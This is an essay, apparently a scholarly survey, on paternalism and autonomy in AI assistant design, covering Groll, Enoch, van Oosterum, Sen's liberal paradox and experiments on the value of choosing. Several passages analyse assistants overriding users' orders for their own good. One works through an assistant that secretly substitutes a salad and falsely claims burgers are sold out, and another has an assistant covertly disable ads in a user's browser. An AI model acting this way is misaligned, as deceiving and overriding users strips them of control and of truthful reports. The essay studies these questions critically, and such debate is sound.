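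Groll also draws on Stephen Darwall, who thinks the force of a demand depends on the standing of the person making it. Suppose Alice's neighbour tells the assistant to cancel Alice's burger and gives excellent medical reasons. This may be good advice, but it has no force as an order because the neighbour has no standing to give one. Alice's own order has force even if she gives no reasons. Raz and Darwall disagree about where such authority comes from. Raz thinks something more basic can explain it, while Darwall argues that a demand excludes other reasons only if the person making it already has authority.

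This authority over action differs from authority about what is true. If I know that a claim is false, your telling me that it is true gives me no reason to believe it. But I can have a reason to obey your order even if I know that obeying it will do no good. The lunch assistant in Milli and colleagues' model treats the user's order only as evidence of her tastes, although she meant it as an instruction. If the assistant had been certain that dish B suited her better, her order for dish A would have changed nothing.

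### When it is wrong not to defer

Treating a competent person's will as just one consideration isn't always disrespectful. Groll imagines Eleanor, who considers banning trans fats from her company's cafeteria purely for her employees' good. She surveys them and they unanimously oppose the ban, though without particularly good reasons, and she introduces it anyway. Zella's employees ask for the same ban for the sake of their health. Zella agrees that it would be good for them and introduces it. Like Eleanor, she gives her employees' wishes weight only as part of their good, yet she seems to do nothing wrong. Groll suggests the difference is that Eleanor acts partly because she thinks her employees are failing to use their own good judgement.

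By this test, the robot of Milli and colleagues is like Eleanor whenever it disobeys, since it disobeys because it thinks the person has probably made a mistake. The robot may well be right, and Enoch (2016), in *What's Wrong with Paternalism*, asks what could be morally objectionable about a true belief that the evidence supports. Enoch locates the wrong in acting on the belief. Van Oosterum illustrates this with a friend who asks for a loan that you are sure he will spend on something bad for him, perhaps drugs. There is nothing wrong with believing this, but his autonomy is a reason not to refuse him for his own good. Similarly, the assistant may predict that Alice will regret the burger, but it shouldn't refuse her for that reason.

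Groll's later *Paternalism and Rights* (2018) largely accepts this criticism and proposes that competent people have a right to be the only ones who act solely or overridingly for their own good. In one example, Fatima loves loud concerts, won't wear earplugs, and may lose her hearing within a year. She can get to tonight's concert only in Rob's car, so Rob hides his keys. He is free to keep his car to himself, but he violates her right because he hides the keys only for her good. The example helps with the earlier doubt about whether an assistant interferes with Alice if it merely declines to place an order she could place herself, since what matters for Groll is why it declines.

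In *On the Normative Connection between Paternalism and Rights*, Sheintul (2022) objects that this right is too broad. Amy would infringe it by giving her colleague Sam a novel for his birthday just to please him. Groll replies that people implicitly authorise such gifts, but Sheintul doubts that being colleagues is enough to imply authorisation. If paternalism violates any one right, Sheintul argues, it is a right against others taking over decisions that are properly one's own. Amy would violate that right if Sam had asked not to be given books and she gave him one anyway, hoping to turn him into a reader. This narrower right suits assistants better. An assistant that reminds Alice to drink some water acts only for her good, but it doesn't wrong her unless she has told it to stop.

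### Van Oosterum's dilemma

Enoch and Groll both think paternalism towards competent adults is usually wrong but sometimes permissible. Van Oosterum argues that they can't combine this view with the idea that a choice excludes the person's good from consideration.

The test case is Pouting Young Adult, which van Oosterum adapts from Richard Arneson's *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* (2005). Tom is unreasonably upset by a disappointment, perhaps because someone else adopted the shelter rabbit he wanted, and he intends to kill himself. He is neither mentally ill nor incompetent. He knows he would probably change his mind, and he has rejected his friends' appeals to think of his own well-being. Van Oosterum thinks it is right to stop him.

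If Tom's choice excludes his good as a reason to interfere, then his good can't justify stopping him, however much he stands to lose, because an exclusionary reason isn't weighed against the reasons it excludes. And if paternalism towards Tom isn't permissible, it is hard to think of a competent adult towards whom it would be.

Suppose instead that Tom's choice usually takes priority over what is good for him, but not when enough is at stake. His choice is then one consideration to be weighed against his good. Raz warned that if exclusionary reasons had to compete with the reasons they exclude, they would exclude only those they outweigh, and so would not be distinctive.

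The designer of an AI assistant faces the same dilemma. If Alice's choice rules out any consideration of her own good, the assistant must help her carry it out even when she will die as a result, as long as nobody else is affected. If her choice only has a large weight, the designer has to decide how large, and the assistant has to weigh her choice against an estimate of her good.

Grill (2010), in *Anti-paternalism and Invalidation of Reasons*, points out that anti-paternalists can't measure how voluntary a choice is by how reasonable it is, because they aim to protect choices that aren't perfectly reasonable. This is a problem for defenders of exclusion who say that nobody who wants to die over a rabbit can be choosing competently. In another of Grill's cases, a woman who wants to live is about to cross a bridge. She is calm, intelligent and as well informed about the bridge as we are,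 but we have thought harder about whether it is safe, and we are convinced that it will collapse. If there is no time to persuade her, exclusion seems to forbid us to stop her from crossing.

Grill also objects that exclusion makes the justification for interfering change abruptly. A person's good counts in full when her choice is slightly below the required level of voluntariness, and not at all when it is slightly above. An assistant that followed this rule could switch from managing Alice to obeying her because of a small change in its estimate of how voluntary her choice was.

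### Ways out of the dilemma

The philosopher David Owens distinguishes wronging someone from acting wrongly. If you break a promise to meet a friend because you stop to help someone hit by a car, you wrong your friend but do the right thing. Similarly, stopping Tom may wrong him and still be the right thing to do.

This reply doesn't work for every theory of exclusion. Parry (2024) compares a person's good to her body and property in *Why Paternalism is Wrong (When it is Wrong)*. On this view, she has a right to control whether others use her good, and when she rejects a benefit, they may not justify what they do by citing it. Van Oosterum objects that whatever makes it right to stop Tom must then be something other than his good. If the reason is his family's grief, for instance, stopping him is no longer paternalism.

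The comparison with property doesn't seem to help, even though trespassing is sometimes justified. Someone who runs across a farmer's field to save a drowning child relies on the child's need, which the farmer doesn't control, whereas someone who stops Tom for his own sake relies on Tom's well-being, which he has put off limits as a reason. Van Oosterum also finds it mysterious how reasons about a person's well-being could belong to that person at all.

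Parry's theory has since appeared in a journal, and LSE's *Why Paternalism Is Wrong (When It Is Wrong)* (2026) summarises it. In this version, people commit a trespass when they try to benefit someone "without adequately consulting" her will. This seems to cover Sabina, who never asked Ernest, and an assistant that acts for Alice's good before she has formed a view. But anyone who accepts a right against such trespasses still needs to explain what could justify stopping Tom.

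Another response is to limit what a choice excludes, as with Colin's promise. Perhaps Tom's choice excludes ordinary benefits and harms, but not the loss of his life. Van Oosterum tries to set this limit using several theories of well-being and finds each attempt arbitrary or mistaken about Tom. If well-being consists of a list of objective goods, someone has to say which of them a choice can exclude. If it consists of satisfying informed desires, Tom's desire already counts as informed. If it consists of pleasure and the absence of pain, the exclusion could end above some threshold of harm, but it is unclear why death should pass that threshold and excruciating pain should not. An outsider would also be setting the threshold, though the purpose of exclusion was to leave such matters to the person herself.

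A threshold is often reasonable even when its exact position is debatable, as with a speed limit. It can also answer Raz's worry, because excluding a reason differs from outweighing it when other reasons are present. Suppose that Alice's choice has a weight of 7, that the burger is 6 units worse for her than the salad, and that its smell is 2 units worse for her flatmate. If the assistant adds everything up, the harms total 8, which outweighs Alice's choice, so it refuses to order the burger. If her choice instead excludes harms to her below a threshold of 7, only the flatmate's 2 units count against the burger, and the assistant orders it. The drawback is that the assistant has to assess the harm to Alice to find out whether it may ignore that harm.

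Excluding a reason also differs from ranking it lower in a strict order of priority, like the one Benavoli and colleagues proposed for shutdown instructions. Grill explains that a lower-ranked reason can still break a tie, whereas an excluded reason can't decide anything. A designer also can't build exclusion into an assistant by ranking health, sleep and choice once and applying that ranking everywhere. Alice's health matters more than her neighbours' sleep, so an ambulance may use its siren. Her neighbours' sleep matters more than her wish to play loud music at 3 a.m., but her choice to eat a burger excludes her health from consideration.

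Groll's later theory allows a different reply. The right it describes need not be absolute, so it could be permissible to infringe Tom's right when his life is at stake. But as Sheintul notes, someone who permissibly infringes a right still has obligations afterwards, such as to apologise. Tom's friends might owe him an apology or an explanation for stopping him, whereas an assistant that merely finds that the salad scores higher owes Alice nothing.

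### Weighing a choice without excluding anything

Van Oosterum would rather give up exclusion. On this view, a person's well-being is always a valid reason to interfere, and her autonomy is a reason not to. Other facts, called modifiers, strengthen or weaken these reasons. Rush-hour traffic, for example, weakens your reason to go out for fried chicken without itself being a reason against going. In Tom's case, the good life he may have ahead of him strengthens the reason to stop him, and the reason to leave him alone is weaker because the choice doesn't seem very significant even to him. Paternalism is wrong when someone interferes for the sake of a person's well-being but the reason not to interfere is stronger, and van Oosterum thinks this could be true in most cases.

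This doesn't have to mean treating everyone like Carl. Structural decisiveness combines two ideas: the force of Bob's refusal doesn't come from his good, and once he refuses, reasons based on his good no longer count. One can accept the first idea and reject the second. Alice's choice would then have a weight of its own, separate from the benefit $v$ she gets from having her way. Even if the assistant could prove that she wouldn't mind being ignored, it would still have a reason to obey her.

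How an assistant interferes could also affect the weighing. Cholbi (2016), in *Paternalism and our Rational Powers*, compares two ways to make a friend more frugal. You could insist that she not give you a birthday present, or disable the pop-up advertisements on her computer that feed her compulsive spending. Cholbi finds the second more objectionable because it intrudes further on how she makes decisions. An assistant with access to Alice's browser could disable such advertisements without her noticing.

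Van Oosterum reports that Enoch, commenting on a draft, objected that weighing Tom's reasons for him may already be meddling in his business. Van Oosterum replies that everyone who settles the conflict, including the anti-paternalist, imposes a view about it. This is true, but some views require much more judgement than others. To follow a choice that excludes Alice's good, the assistant mainly needs to know what she chose and whether she was competent to choose it. To weigh the choice, it also has to estimate her good and how much the choice matters to her, which brings back all the difficulties of predicting regret and working out what an informed Alice would want.

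Arneson would go further than van Oosterum. *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* concludes that no case against hard paternalism succeeds, because even Feinberg's arguments, which it considers the best, fail.

### Cancelling an appointment

Suppose Alice asks her assistant to cancel tomorrow's dental check-up because she wants to sleep in. She is competent and knows what the check-up is for. The assistant estimates that missing it would be 2 units worse for her, but that having her way is worth 3 units to her. Now suppose the appointment is instead a scan that could catch a serious illness early, and missing it would be 200 units worse for her. She knows this too, and still just wants to sleep in.

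| View | Check-up | Scan |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's choice matters only as part of her good | Cancels, because 3 is more than 2 | Refuses to cancel, because 200 is more than 3 |
| Her choice excludes her good as a motive (Enoch, and Groll in 2012) | Cancels without comparing the numbers | Cancels, unless the exclusion doesn't extend to serious dangers |
| Her choice stops others from citing her good as a justification (Parry) | Cancels | Cancels, unless something other than her good justifies refusing |
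| She has a right that others not act solely for her good (Groll in 2018) | Cancels | May refuse if the danger justifies infringing the right, and then owes her an explanation or apology |
| Her choice and her good both have weight (van Oosterum) | Cancels, because little is at stake | Refuses, because a great deal is at stake and the choice means little to her |

The assistants in the first and last rows behave alike here, but they can act differently if Alice has another reason for cancelling. Suppose her religion forbids the treatment that the scan might lead to, and she has thought hard about this. Van Oosterum considers a Jehovah's Witness's refusal of a blood transfusion to be a valuable exercise of autonomy, and accepts that others might then have no business saving the patient's life. An assistant that followed this view would probably cancel the scan. One that counted Alice's choice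 only as part of her good would keep the scan unless living by her faith were worth more than 200 units to her. On any of these views, the assistant may first remind her what the scan is for, just as Bob's doctor may try to change his mind.

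## Whether preference satisfaction can supply anti-paternalism by itself

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell divides anti-paternalism into two kinds of deference. One is to follow a person's own ultimate preferences rather than someone else's theory of what is good for her. The other is to respect her right to choose imprudently, for instance by favouring a weak preference she has now over a strong one she will have later.

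An assistant that aims to satisfy Alice's preferences provides the first kind automatically. Suppose she would rather eat what she likes than live long, and would still say so in ten years or after any amount of reading. The assistant then has no grounds for bringing her the salad, whatever doctors think of her priorities. The same aim protects drinkers from a campaigner who wants to close the bars because drink is sinful. Closing them for that reason would not serve the drinkers' preferences, so the assistant would not help.

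Preference satisfaction alone does not supply the second kind. An imprudent choice satisfies a person's preferences less well over time, so an assistant that aims only to satisfy preferences must count it as bad. The burger that scored −6 was such a choice. In *Normative Economics and Paternalism*, Hédoin (2015) finds the same gap in welfare economics. Economists can correct people's preferences for mistakes, or treat a person as a series of selves who want different things. Hédoin argues that neither approach accounts for the role of autonomy in the dispute over paternalism.

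A defender of preference satisfaction can still try to derive the second kind of deference from the first, by arguing that people may end up with more of what they prefer if assistants leave their imprudent choices alone. There are four main arguments for this, and each relies on some fact about people or machines. We can test each one by imagining a case without that fact and seeing whether the assistant still has a reason to do what Alice says.

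### People know their own good best

In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argued that even the most ordinary person knows her own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can. When society overrules her, it relies on general presumptions, which may be false, or true of most people but not of her. If Mill is right, she will usually satisfy her preferences better by choosing for herself.

Mill was comparing the individual with legislators and neighbours, who have to rely on general presumptions about her. An assistant that has brought Alice four hundred meals, and heard what she thought of each, does not. The lunch assistant was already 90% sure which dish suited its user better, but the user ordered the better dish only 73% of the time. The philosopher Sarah Conly, in *Against Autonomy*, thinks that people generally don't reason very well, and that there is often no justification for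 leaving them to suffer the consequences.

*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of people failing to benefit fully from good advice. In the study, 243 people bargained in groups of three, trading coloured chips worth different amounts to each player. In one game an AI adviser suggested trades, in another an AI coach commented on the player's own proposals, and in a third the player could let an AI delegate take the turn. All three used the same model. Groups gained significantly more only when they had access to the delegate. With the adviser and the coach, players often changed or ignored the AI's suggestions, and so lost much of the benefit.

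These players could only be wrong about means, because the researchers had told them what each chip was worth to them. Nobody assigns Alice a value for burgers, so it is much harder to show that an assistant knows what she wants better than she does. A common way of testing AI agents can't show this. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), 296 people chose between lotteries and also described their preferences in writing. The experiment compares an AI given the description with one given data on the choices, and scores each by how well it predicts what the person chose. This scoring counts every disagreement between the AI and the person as the AI's error.

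So Mill's argument still works when the question is what a person's ends are, but it doesn't protect imprudent choices. Suppose Alice tells the assistant that she has thought about the burger, that the salad would satisfy her preferences better over the next ten days, and that she wants the burger anyway. She and the assistant now agree about her good. If she is the best judge of it, as Mill assumes, her own judgement counts against the burger and gives the assistant a reason to refuse her.

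### A rule to prevent errors and abuse

A designer could accept that some overrides would benefit users and still forbid all of them, because the assistant can't reliably tell which ones would. Mill likewise thought the strongest argument against public interference in personal conduct was that the public, when it does interfere, will probably do so wrongly and in the wrong place. The argument is stronger for an assistant that serves millions of people, since a single false assumption about diet could make dinner worse for millions of them. If the assistant may override people for their own good, its developer could also misuse that power to steer them towards products it sells.

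Suppose a correct override gains the user 1 unit and a mistaken one costs her 3. If the assistant is right 70% of the time, overriding has an average value of

$$0.7(1) - 0.3(3) = -0.2$$

so a rule of always deferring is better. At 90% accuracy the average is +0.6, and the rule makes users worse off. The two policies break even at 75%. If the risk of abuse adds an average cost of 0.5 units to each override, the break-even point rises to 87.5%.

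Now imagine an assistant that runs on Alice's own computer, where no company can alter it, and that is right about her 99% of the time. A rule of deference would leave her almost a unit worse off each time it prevented an override. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart used the term "rule worship" for keeping a rule when you know that breaking it would do more good. A preference theorist who insisted on deference here would be open to this charge.

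The theorist could answer that an unreliable assistant may also estimate its accuracy at 99%, so designers should not let an assistant's confidence exempt it from the rule. This is a good reason to make assistants defer while their developers can't verify how accurate they are, and it is probably the most practically important of the four arguments. But it makes Alice's freedom to make bad choices depend on whether developers can verify the assistant's accuracy. Once they could, they would have no reason to keep the rule, even though nothing about Alice or her choice had changed.

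### Resentment and lost trust

People dislike being overruled, and an assistant that counts their preferences has to count that dislike too. In the earlier calculation, a week of resentment was enough to make ordering the burger the better option. Alice might also hide things from the assistant or stop using it, and then it could not serve her at all.

This argument works only if people object to being overridden, and not only to mistaken overrides. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) examines whether users' dissatisfaction comes from errors in an agent's work or from the agent going beyond what they thought they had authorised. Its 20 participants had used chatbots but were new to delegating tasks to an agent that can send emails, write files and run commands. If people mind only the errors, a well-judged override will not reduce their trust in the assistant.

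An assistant that avoids overriding people only because they resent it has a reason to override them in secret, since Alice can resent being overridden only if she knows about it. Suppose the assistant orders the salad and falsely tells her that the restaurant has run out of burgers. She believes it and isn't upset, so there is no resentment to count, and the salad is again 6 units better for her than the burger. If there is a 10% chance that she will find out, and finding out would make her 30 units worse off, the expected loss is 3 units, which is still less than the 6 she gains.

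The argument also favours people who are quick to take offence. Suppose Alice's flatmate orders the same burger and would regret it just as much, but never holds a grudge. On this argument, the assistant should refuse his order and carry out hers. That seems unfair to the flatmate, because his dinner is as much his own business as Alice's is hers.

Alice would presumably be resentful because she thinks that dinner was hers to decide. If she is right, the assistant had a reason to order the burger that didn't depend on her being upset. If she is wrong, her resentment is an unfortunate reaction, and the assistant could just as well prevent it by soothing her.

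A preference theorist has a better reply to the restaurant story. If Alice prefers that nobody deceive or overrule her, the assistant frustrates that preference even if she enjoys the salad and suspects nothing. This is correct, but the reply now relies on what she wants rather than on how she would react, and what she wants is the basis of the remaining argument.

### Wanting to choose for oneself

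Amartya Sen has argued that people can have preferences about how an outcome comes about as well as about the outcome itself. In "Maximization and the Act of Choice" (1997), he describes a guest at a garden party who can see which chair is the most comfortable. The guest would be delighted if the host led them to it, but takes a different one when left to choose. So whether the guest wants the most comfortable chair depends on who chooses. Alice's preferences about dinner may also depend on who chooses, if she ranks a meal she chose above the same meal chosen for her.

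If so, an assistant that satisfies preferences has to count choosing for herself as one of the things she wants. Economists have tried to measure how much people want to choose for themselves. This is difficult because choosing usually gets people something they like better, so a person who insists on it may only care about the result.

Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, asked people to bet on either themselves or a partner to answer a quiz question correctly, and to estimate how likely each was to do so. Given these estimates, participants would have bet on themselves 56.4% of the time if they had cared only about money. They actually did so 64.9% of the time, and the average participant was willing to give up between 8% and 15% of expected earnings to keep control. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, also found that people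 accept material losses to keep a decision for themselves, though in their experiment the decision affected someone else's payoff too.

A more direct method comes from Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2026), in *Choosing (not) to choose*. Each participant first makes ten choices between two lotteries. One lottery stays the same while the top prize in the other changes, until the researchers can estimate the prize at which she is indifferent between them. They then offer her those two lotteries and measure what she would pay to pick one herself instead of letting another person pick for her. Since she likes them equally, choosing can't get her a better lottery. If she chooses for herself at a price $p$, the value to her is

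$$V = U(A) + d - p$$

and if someone else chooses, it is just $U(A)$, the value of either lottery. She should therefore pay whenever $d$, the value she places on choosing, is greater than $p$.

Among 1,422 participants, 53.8% would pay to choose for themselves, 27.1% would pay to have someone else choose for them, and 19.1% would pay for neither. On average, people valued choosing at 5% of what the lotteries were worth. Those who wanted to choose would pay 14%, and those who wanted to avoid choosing would pay 9%. The overall average was similar among the half of participants whose earlier choices were highly consistent, so errors in finding the point of indifference probably don't explain the result.

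Part of what people pay for seems to be keeping other people out of the decision. When the alternative was a coin toss instead of a human, the average payment fell by half, though 46.7% would still pay. *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (2020), which reports experiments in France and Japan, separates the desires for independence from others, for power and for self-reliance, and finds that only self-reliance matters significantly. The two results are hard to reconcile, because someone who only wants to rely on herself should object to a coin toss as much as to another person deciding for her. The experiments used different tasks, which may explain some of the difference.

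Some people may also want to help produce the result. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* suggests that such a preference can explain several earlier findings. For example, people are unwilling to use algorithms that predict far better than they do unless they can slightly affect the prediction.

It isn't clear whether people regard an AI more like a stranger or a coin. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025), in *Delegating in the Age of AI*, let participants delegate hiring and forecasting decisions to an AI or to another person. Participants delegated too little to both, even when they knew both would outperform them, but they were more willing to delegate to the AI. In the bargaining games, 44% of players liked the adviser best and only 19% the delegate, although the delegate was the one that raised their group's gains.

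The wish to choose also depends on the task. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* about 45 tasks that an AI agent might do for them. People were more willing to hand over travel and communication tasks than those involving physical or mental health. They wanted less automation where they thought it would make an activity less fulfilling. Many would let the AI do most of the work as long as they made the final decision.

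### How much protection this gives a choice

The user who ordered dish A was going to get dish B, because overriding her had an expected gain of 0.54 units. Suppose she also values having her order followed at 0.3 units. Overriding her still gains

$$0.54 - 0.3 = 0.24$$

so the assistant brings dish B. If she values it at 0.7 units, overriding her loses 0.16 units, and the assistant brings dish A.

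Even valuing her choice at 0.7 units may not protect her for long. If the assistant's confidence in dish B before she orders rises from 90% to 95%, overriding an order for A has an expected gain of 0.75 units, so she gets dish B again. To be sure of getting what she orders, whatever the assistant learns about her tastes, she would have to value choosing at more than the 1 unit that separates the better dish from the worse one.

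The experiments give a rough idea of who would be protected. If lunch is worth 10 units, the average premium of 5% is 0.5 units, which is just too little to get her dish A. The 14% premium of those who wanted to choose is 1.4 units, which is more than enough. The experiments used lotteries rather than lunches, and Freundt and colleagues warn that the desire to choose may depend heavily on context. But premiums of this size would do little to protect a patient whose assistant expects to double her chance of recovery by overriding her.

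The user might say that this misdescribes what she wants. If the assistant brings B whatever she orders, she isn't really choosing even on the days when she orders B. Suppose she places a value of 0.3 units on her order determining which dish she gets, whichever dish she names. With an assistant that always brings B, she then loses 0.3 units every day. She gets the better dish 90% of the time instead of 73%, but that gains her only 0.17 units a day, so she is better off with an assistant that always obeys.

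This improves the argument, because a fairly weak preference is now enough. But it works only if the assistant compares whole policies, since for today's order alone the gain is still 0.54 units and the loss 0.3. And if she values settling the matter at only 0.1 units, always bringing B is the better policy too.

Some people don't value choosing at all. Suppose one of the 27.1% who would pay to avoid it would pay 0.1 units, but one day he orders dish A anyway. If following his order has a value of −0.1, overriding him gains 0.64 units, so the assistant has more reason to override him than to override a user who enjoys choosing. Yet he has given an order like anyone else's. Similarly, Bob's doctor doesn't need to find out whether Bob enjoys making medical decisions before accepting that he has refused surgery. In Groll's terms, a preference for choosing can make a person's will substantially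 decisive but not structurally decisive.

### Two readers and one book

So far, the conflict has been between one person's choice and her own preferences. *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (Sen 1970) proves that letting each person decide some matters for himself can also conflict with what everyone prefers, even if no one makes a mistake.

Two men, usually called Prude and Lewd, have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel notorious for its sex scenes. Either Prude reads it, or Lewd reads it, or nobody does. They rank the three options as follows:

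| | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

A passage quoted in the blog post *Lewd and Prude* (2009) explains their reasons. Lewd would enjoy the book, but would enjoy corrupting Prude even more. Prude would like nobody to read it, but thinks it would be less dangerous for him to read it than for Lewd to.

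Sen looks for a method of ranking the options for Prude and Lewd together. It must work whatever preferences people have and satisfy two principles. Under the Pareto principle, if everyone prefers one option to another, the method must rank the preferred option higher. Under minimal liberalism, at least two people must each have some pair of options, such as reading a book or leaving it unread, that the method ranks according to their own preference. Let $P$ stand for Prude reading the book, $L$ for Lewd reading it, and $N$ for nobody reading it.

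1. Whether Prude reads it or nobody does is Prude's business. He would rather nobody did, so $N$ ranks above $P$.
2. Whether Lewd reads it or nobody does is Lewd's business. He would rather read it, so $L$ ranks above $N$.
3. Both men would rather Prude read it than Lewd, so by the Pareto principle $P$ ranks above $L$.

Together these give

$$P \succ L \succ N \succ P$$

Each option ranks below another, so there is no best option. No method can satisfy both principles for every set of preferences.

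Suppose the two men share a flat and an assistant, which has to decide who gets the book. If it lets each man decide whether to read the book himself, Prude turns it down and Lewd reads it, though both would have preferred Prude to read it instead. If the assistant gives 3 points for a first choice, 2 for a second and 1 for a third, Prude reading the book scores 5, nobody reading it scores 4, and Lewd reading it scores 3. An assistant that goes by their preferences will therefore press Prude to read the book even though he doesn't want to.

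More information would not help, since neither man is wrong about the book or likely to regret anything. But the theorem depends on people having preferences about what others do. When Alice eats alone and nobody else minds, hers are the only preferences involved, so the Pareto principle can't conflict with them. Sen's version of liberalism also goes by what a person prefers and leaves out the possibility that he might choose something else. So although the theorem shows that giving people what they all prefer doesn't guarantee each of them control over his own affairs, it doesn't show that an assistant should let Alice act against her own preferences.

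### Replies to Sen's theorem

Critics have mostly accepted the proof and questioned the principles. Hillinger and Lapham denied that Sen's condition describes what liberals believe, and Sen remarked in his reply, also titled *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, that he had feared a dispute about definitions. Robert Nozick gave a well-known version of the objection in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). On his view, people exercising their rights remove some outcomes rather than rank them, and any collective ranking applies only to the outcomes that remain. Prude's decision not to read the book rules out $P$, and Lewd's decision to read it rules out $N$, so only $L$ is left and there is no cycle. Lewd reads the book although both men would have preferred that Prude read it, so Nozick keeps personal choice by giving up the Pareto principle.

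Another reply is that the two men can make a deal. If Prude promises to read the book on condition that Lewd doesn't, both get an outcome they prefer, and Prude reads it by his own choice. This works if they actually make the deal, but two people can prefer an outcome without having agreed to it, and Prude may not want to make a promise he would be tempted to break once he started reading. An assistant that gives him the book because both men would prefer the result has assumed an agreement that neither made.

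Perhaps the assistant should ignore preferences about other people's lives. It would then disregard Prude's wish to protect Lewd and Lewd's wish to corrupt Prude. Prude doesn't want to read the book and Lewd does, so Lewd would get it. Chappell gives the example of a young man who wants to leave a traditional community when everyone else in it wants him to stay. Chappell argues that if we value autonomy, it doesn't matter how many people want him to stay, because the decision is about his life.

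Most people will find this convincing about the young man. But the assistant can't tell from a preference's strength whether it should count. His neighbours may want him to stay far more than he wants to leave. To set their wishes aside, the designer must supplement the aim of satisfying preferences with a principle about whose business his life is. Sen suggested that liberty may depend less on rules for collective choice than on people learning to respect each other's personal choices. If Prude and Lewd did so, they would no longer have the preferences that cause the problem.

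A follower of Mill might apply the Pareto principle to rules instead of particular outcomes. Prude and Lewd will disagree about many books, and both may prefer a rule that lets each man choose his own reading, even though they both do worse under it with this book. This argument has the same weakness as the similar argument that a general rule of deference prevents errors. It would give no reason to object if both men were happy for a committee to assign their books.

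### Whether the rest is worth having

Preference theorists can accept most of this and ask what their view leaves out. An assistant that serves preferences will respect Alice's choice when she knows better than it does, when overriding people would lead to errors or abuse, when being overruled would hurt her, and when she wants to decide for herself. None of these reasons applies if the assistant is right about the burger, nobody could misuse its power, and Alice neither resents being overruled nor cares who decides. If the assistant must still obey her, she loses 6 units for the sake of a kind of respect that she doesn't want, and the theorist can reasonably doubt that this respect is worth having. Conly makes the related point that people who would let others hurt themselves irreparably, in the name of autonomy, show less respect for human value than they claim to.

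The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg would disagree. *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* explains that he bases anti-paternalism on personal sovereignty, a right of autonomy that every person has. In his view, if someone voluntarily accepts a risk to herself, that risk is never a good reason for the criminal law to stop her. Her right doesn't depend on how much she enjoys having it.

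The theorist's answer is convincing if Alice doesn't care who decides. It is less convincing for the user at lunch, who valued having her order followed at 0.3 units. She wanted to choose, and the assistant overrode her because it expected a gain of 0.54 units. The theorist can reply that any preference gives way when a stronger one conflicts with it, and that people will trade away the chance to choose, as participants in the lottery experiment would for enough money. But those participants decided for themselves whether to accept the trade, whereas the assistant made it on the user's behalf.

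A designer who thinks avoiding paternalism matters can tell the assistant to respect the user's choices, either as one of its goals or as a limit on how it pursues them. Either instruction adds something to preference satisfaction, so the designer needs a reason for it other than that it would satisfy more of the user's preferences.

### Whether serving actual preferences is neutral

Some people want AI to serve users' actual preferences because they think nothing is objectively valuable. If health and wisdom matter only to those who want them, a designer who tells an assistant to promote them is imposing a personal taste. Giving each user what she wants then looks like the neutral option.

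The belief that nothing is objectively valuable counts against an assistant that promotes what is objectively good for people, but it doesn't favour preference satisfaction over deference. A sceptic about objective value and a believer in it can agree on every fact about Alice, including how much she wants the burger, how much she will regret it, and what she has asked for. None of these facts implies that an assistant should add up her satisfaction over ten days, or that it should do what she asks. If nothing is objectively valuable, then neither satisfying preferences nor respecting choices is. The sceptic may still care more about one than the other, but scepticism isn't a reason to.

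With deference, the assistant doesn't have to judge what is good for Alice, but it still favours her preferences tonight over those she will have next week, when she has to live with the regret. Deference is therefore no more neutral than adding up her preferences, which favours those she will have next week. On Pettigrew's weighted average, the burger won if her preferences tonight had more than a fifth of the weight, and no choice of weight is neutral between the two.

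The designer can't avoid the decision by asking Alice which aim she wants her assistant to have. Suppose she says that it should always do as she tells it. The assistant can treat her answer as binding, or as evidence of which arrangement would best satisfy her preferences. If the answer is only evidence, a year of regretted dinners could outweigh it, and the assistant would then override both the answer and her order for the burger. Asking her how to treat the answer would raise the same question again, so the designer has to settle it before she replies.

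## Which choices an assistant should defer to, and how

A designer who tells an assistant to respect Alice's choices still has to specify which ones and how to respect them. Her choice tonight could limit what she can choose next month. It could also be based on a mistake, contradict an instruction she gave last week, or depend on which dish the assistant mentioned first.

### A goal or a limit

Suppose Alice asks her assistant to sign her up for a two-year gym membership that she can't cancel. If she paid by the month instead, she could decide again in each of the other 23 months. An assistant that aims to maximise the number of choices she makes for herself should therefore refuse, overriding one choice to protect 23. It should sign her up if it instead treats her choices as a limit on what it may do.

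The philosopher Philip Pettit describes this as the difference between promoting a value and honouring it. Someone who promotes freedom of choice tries to bring about as much of it as possible, while someone who honours it respects other people's choices in her own conduct, even if overriding some of them would produce more freedom. Nozick makes a similar distinction about rights. A person could aim to minimise the number of rights violations, which might require her to violate one person's rights to protect several others, or she could treat rights as side constraints, which rule out certain actions whatever her goals are.

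Chappell argues that valuing autonomy means aiming to promote it. Suppose a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and you can stop it only by pushing a large man off a footbridge onto the tracks. People often say that respect for autonomy forbids the push, because the man should decide what happens to his body. Chappell replies that the five also want to decide what happens to theirs. If you push the man, five people get the futures they want instead of one. Chappell still supports a right not to be killed or used without permission, but defends it by its good effects rather than by appeal to autonomy.

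Nozick answers that the man gets nothing in return for his life, because all the benefit goes to other people. This doesn't help much with the gym, since Alice herself would get the 23 later choices. A defender of the limit has to say instead that Alice should decide how to trade one choice now against many later. That is plausible, because adults use up future options when they marry, have children or spend their savings, and few would want anyone to stop them for the sake of their future freedom.

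An assistant could follow a rule against overriding Alice's choices by doing nothing, so it also needs a goal to pursue within that limit, such as satisfying her preferences. The rule applies only to the assistant's own actions. If Alice's flatmate cancels her dinner order, the rule doesn't require the assistant to restore it.

### Assistants that maximise a person's options

Some researchers have built assistants that treat a person's freedom as a goal. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, used a quantity called empowerment, which measures how much a person's actions can affect what happens:

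$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(A \mid s)} I(A; S_T \mid s)$$

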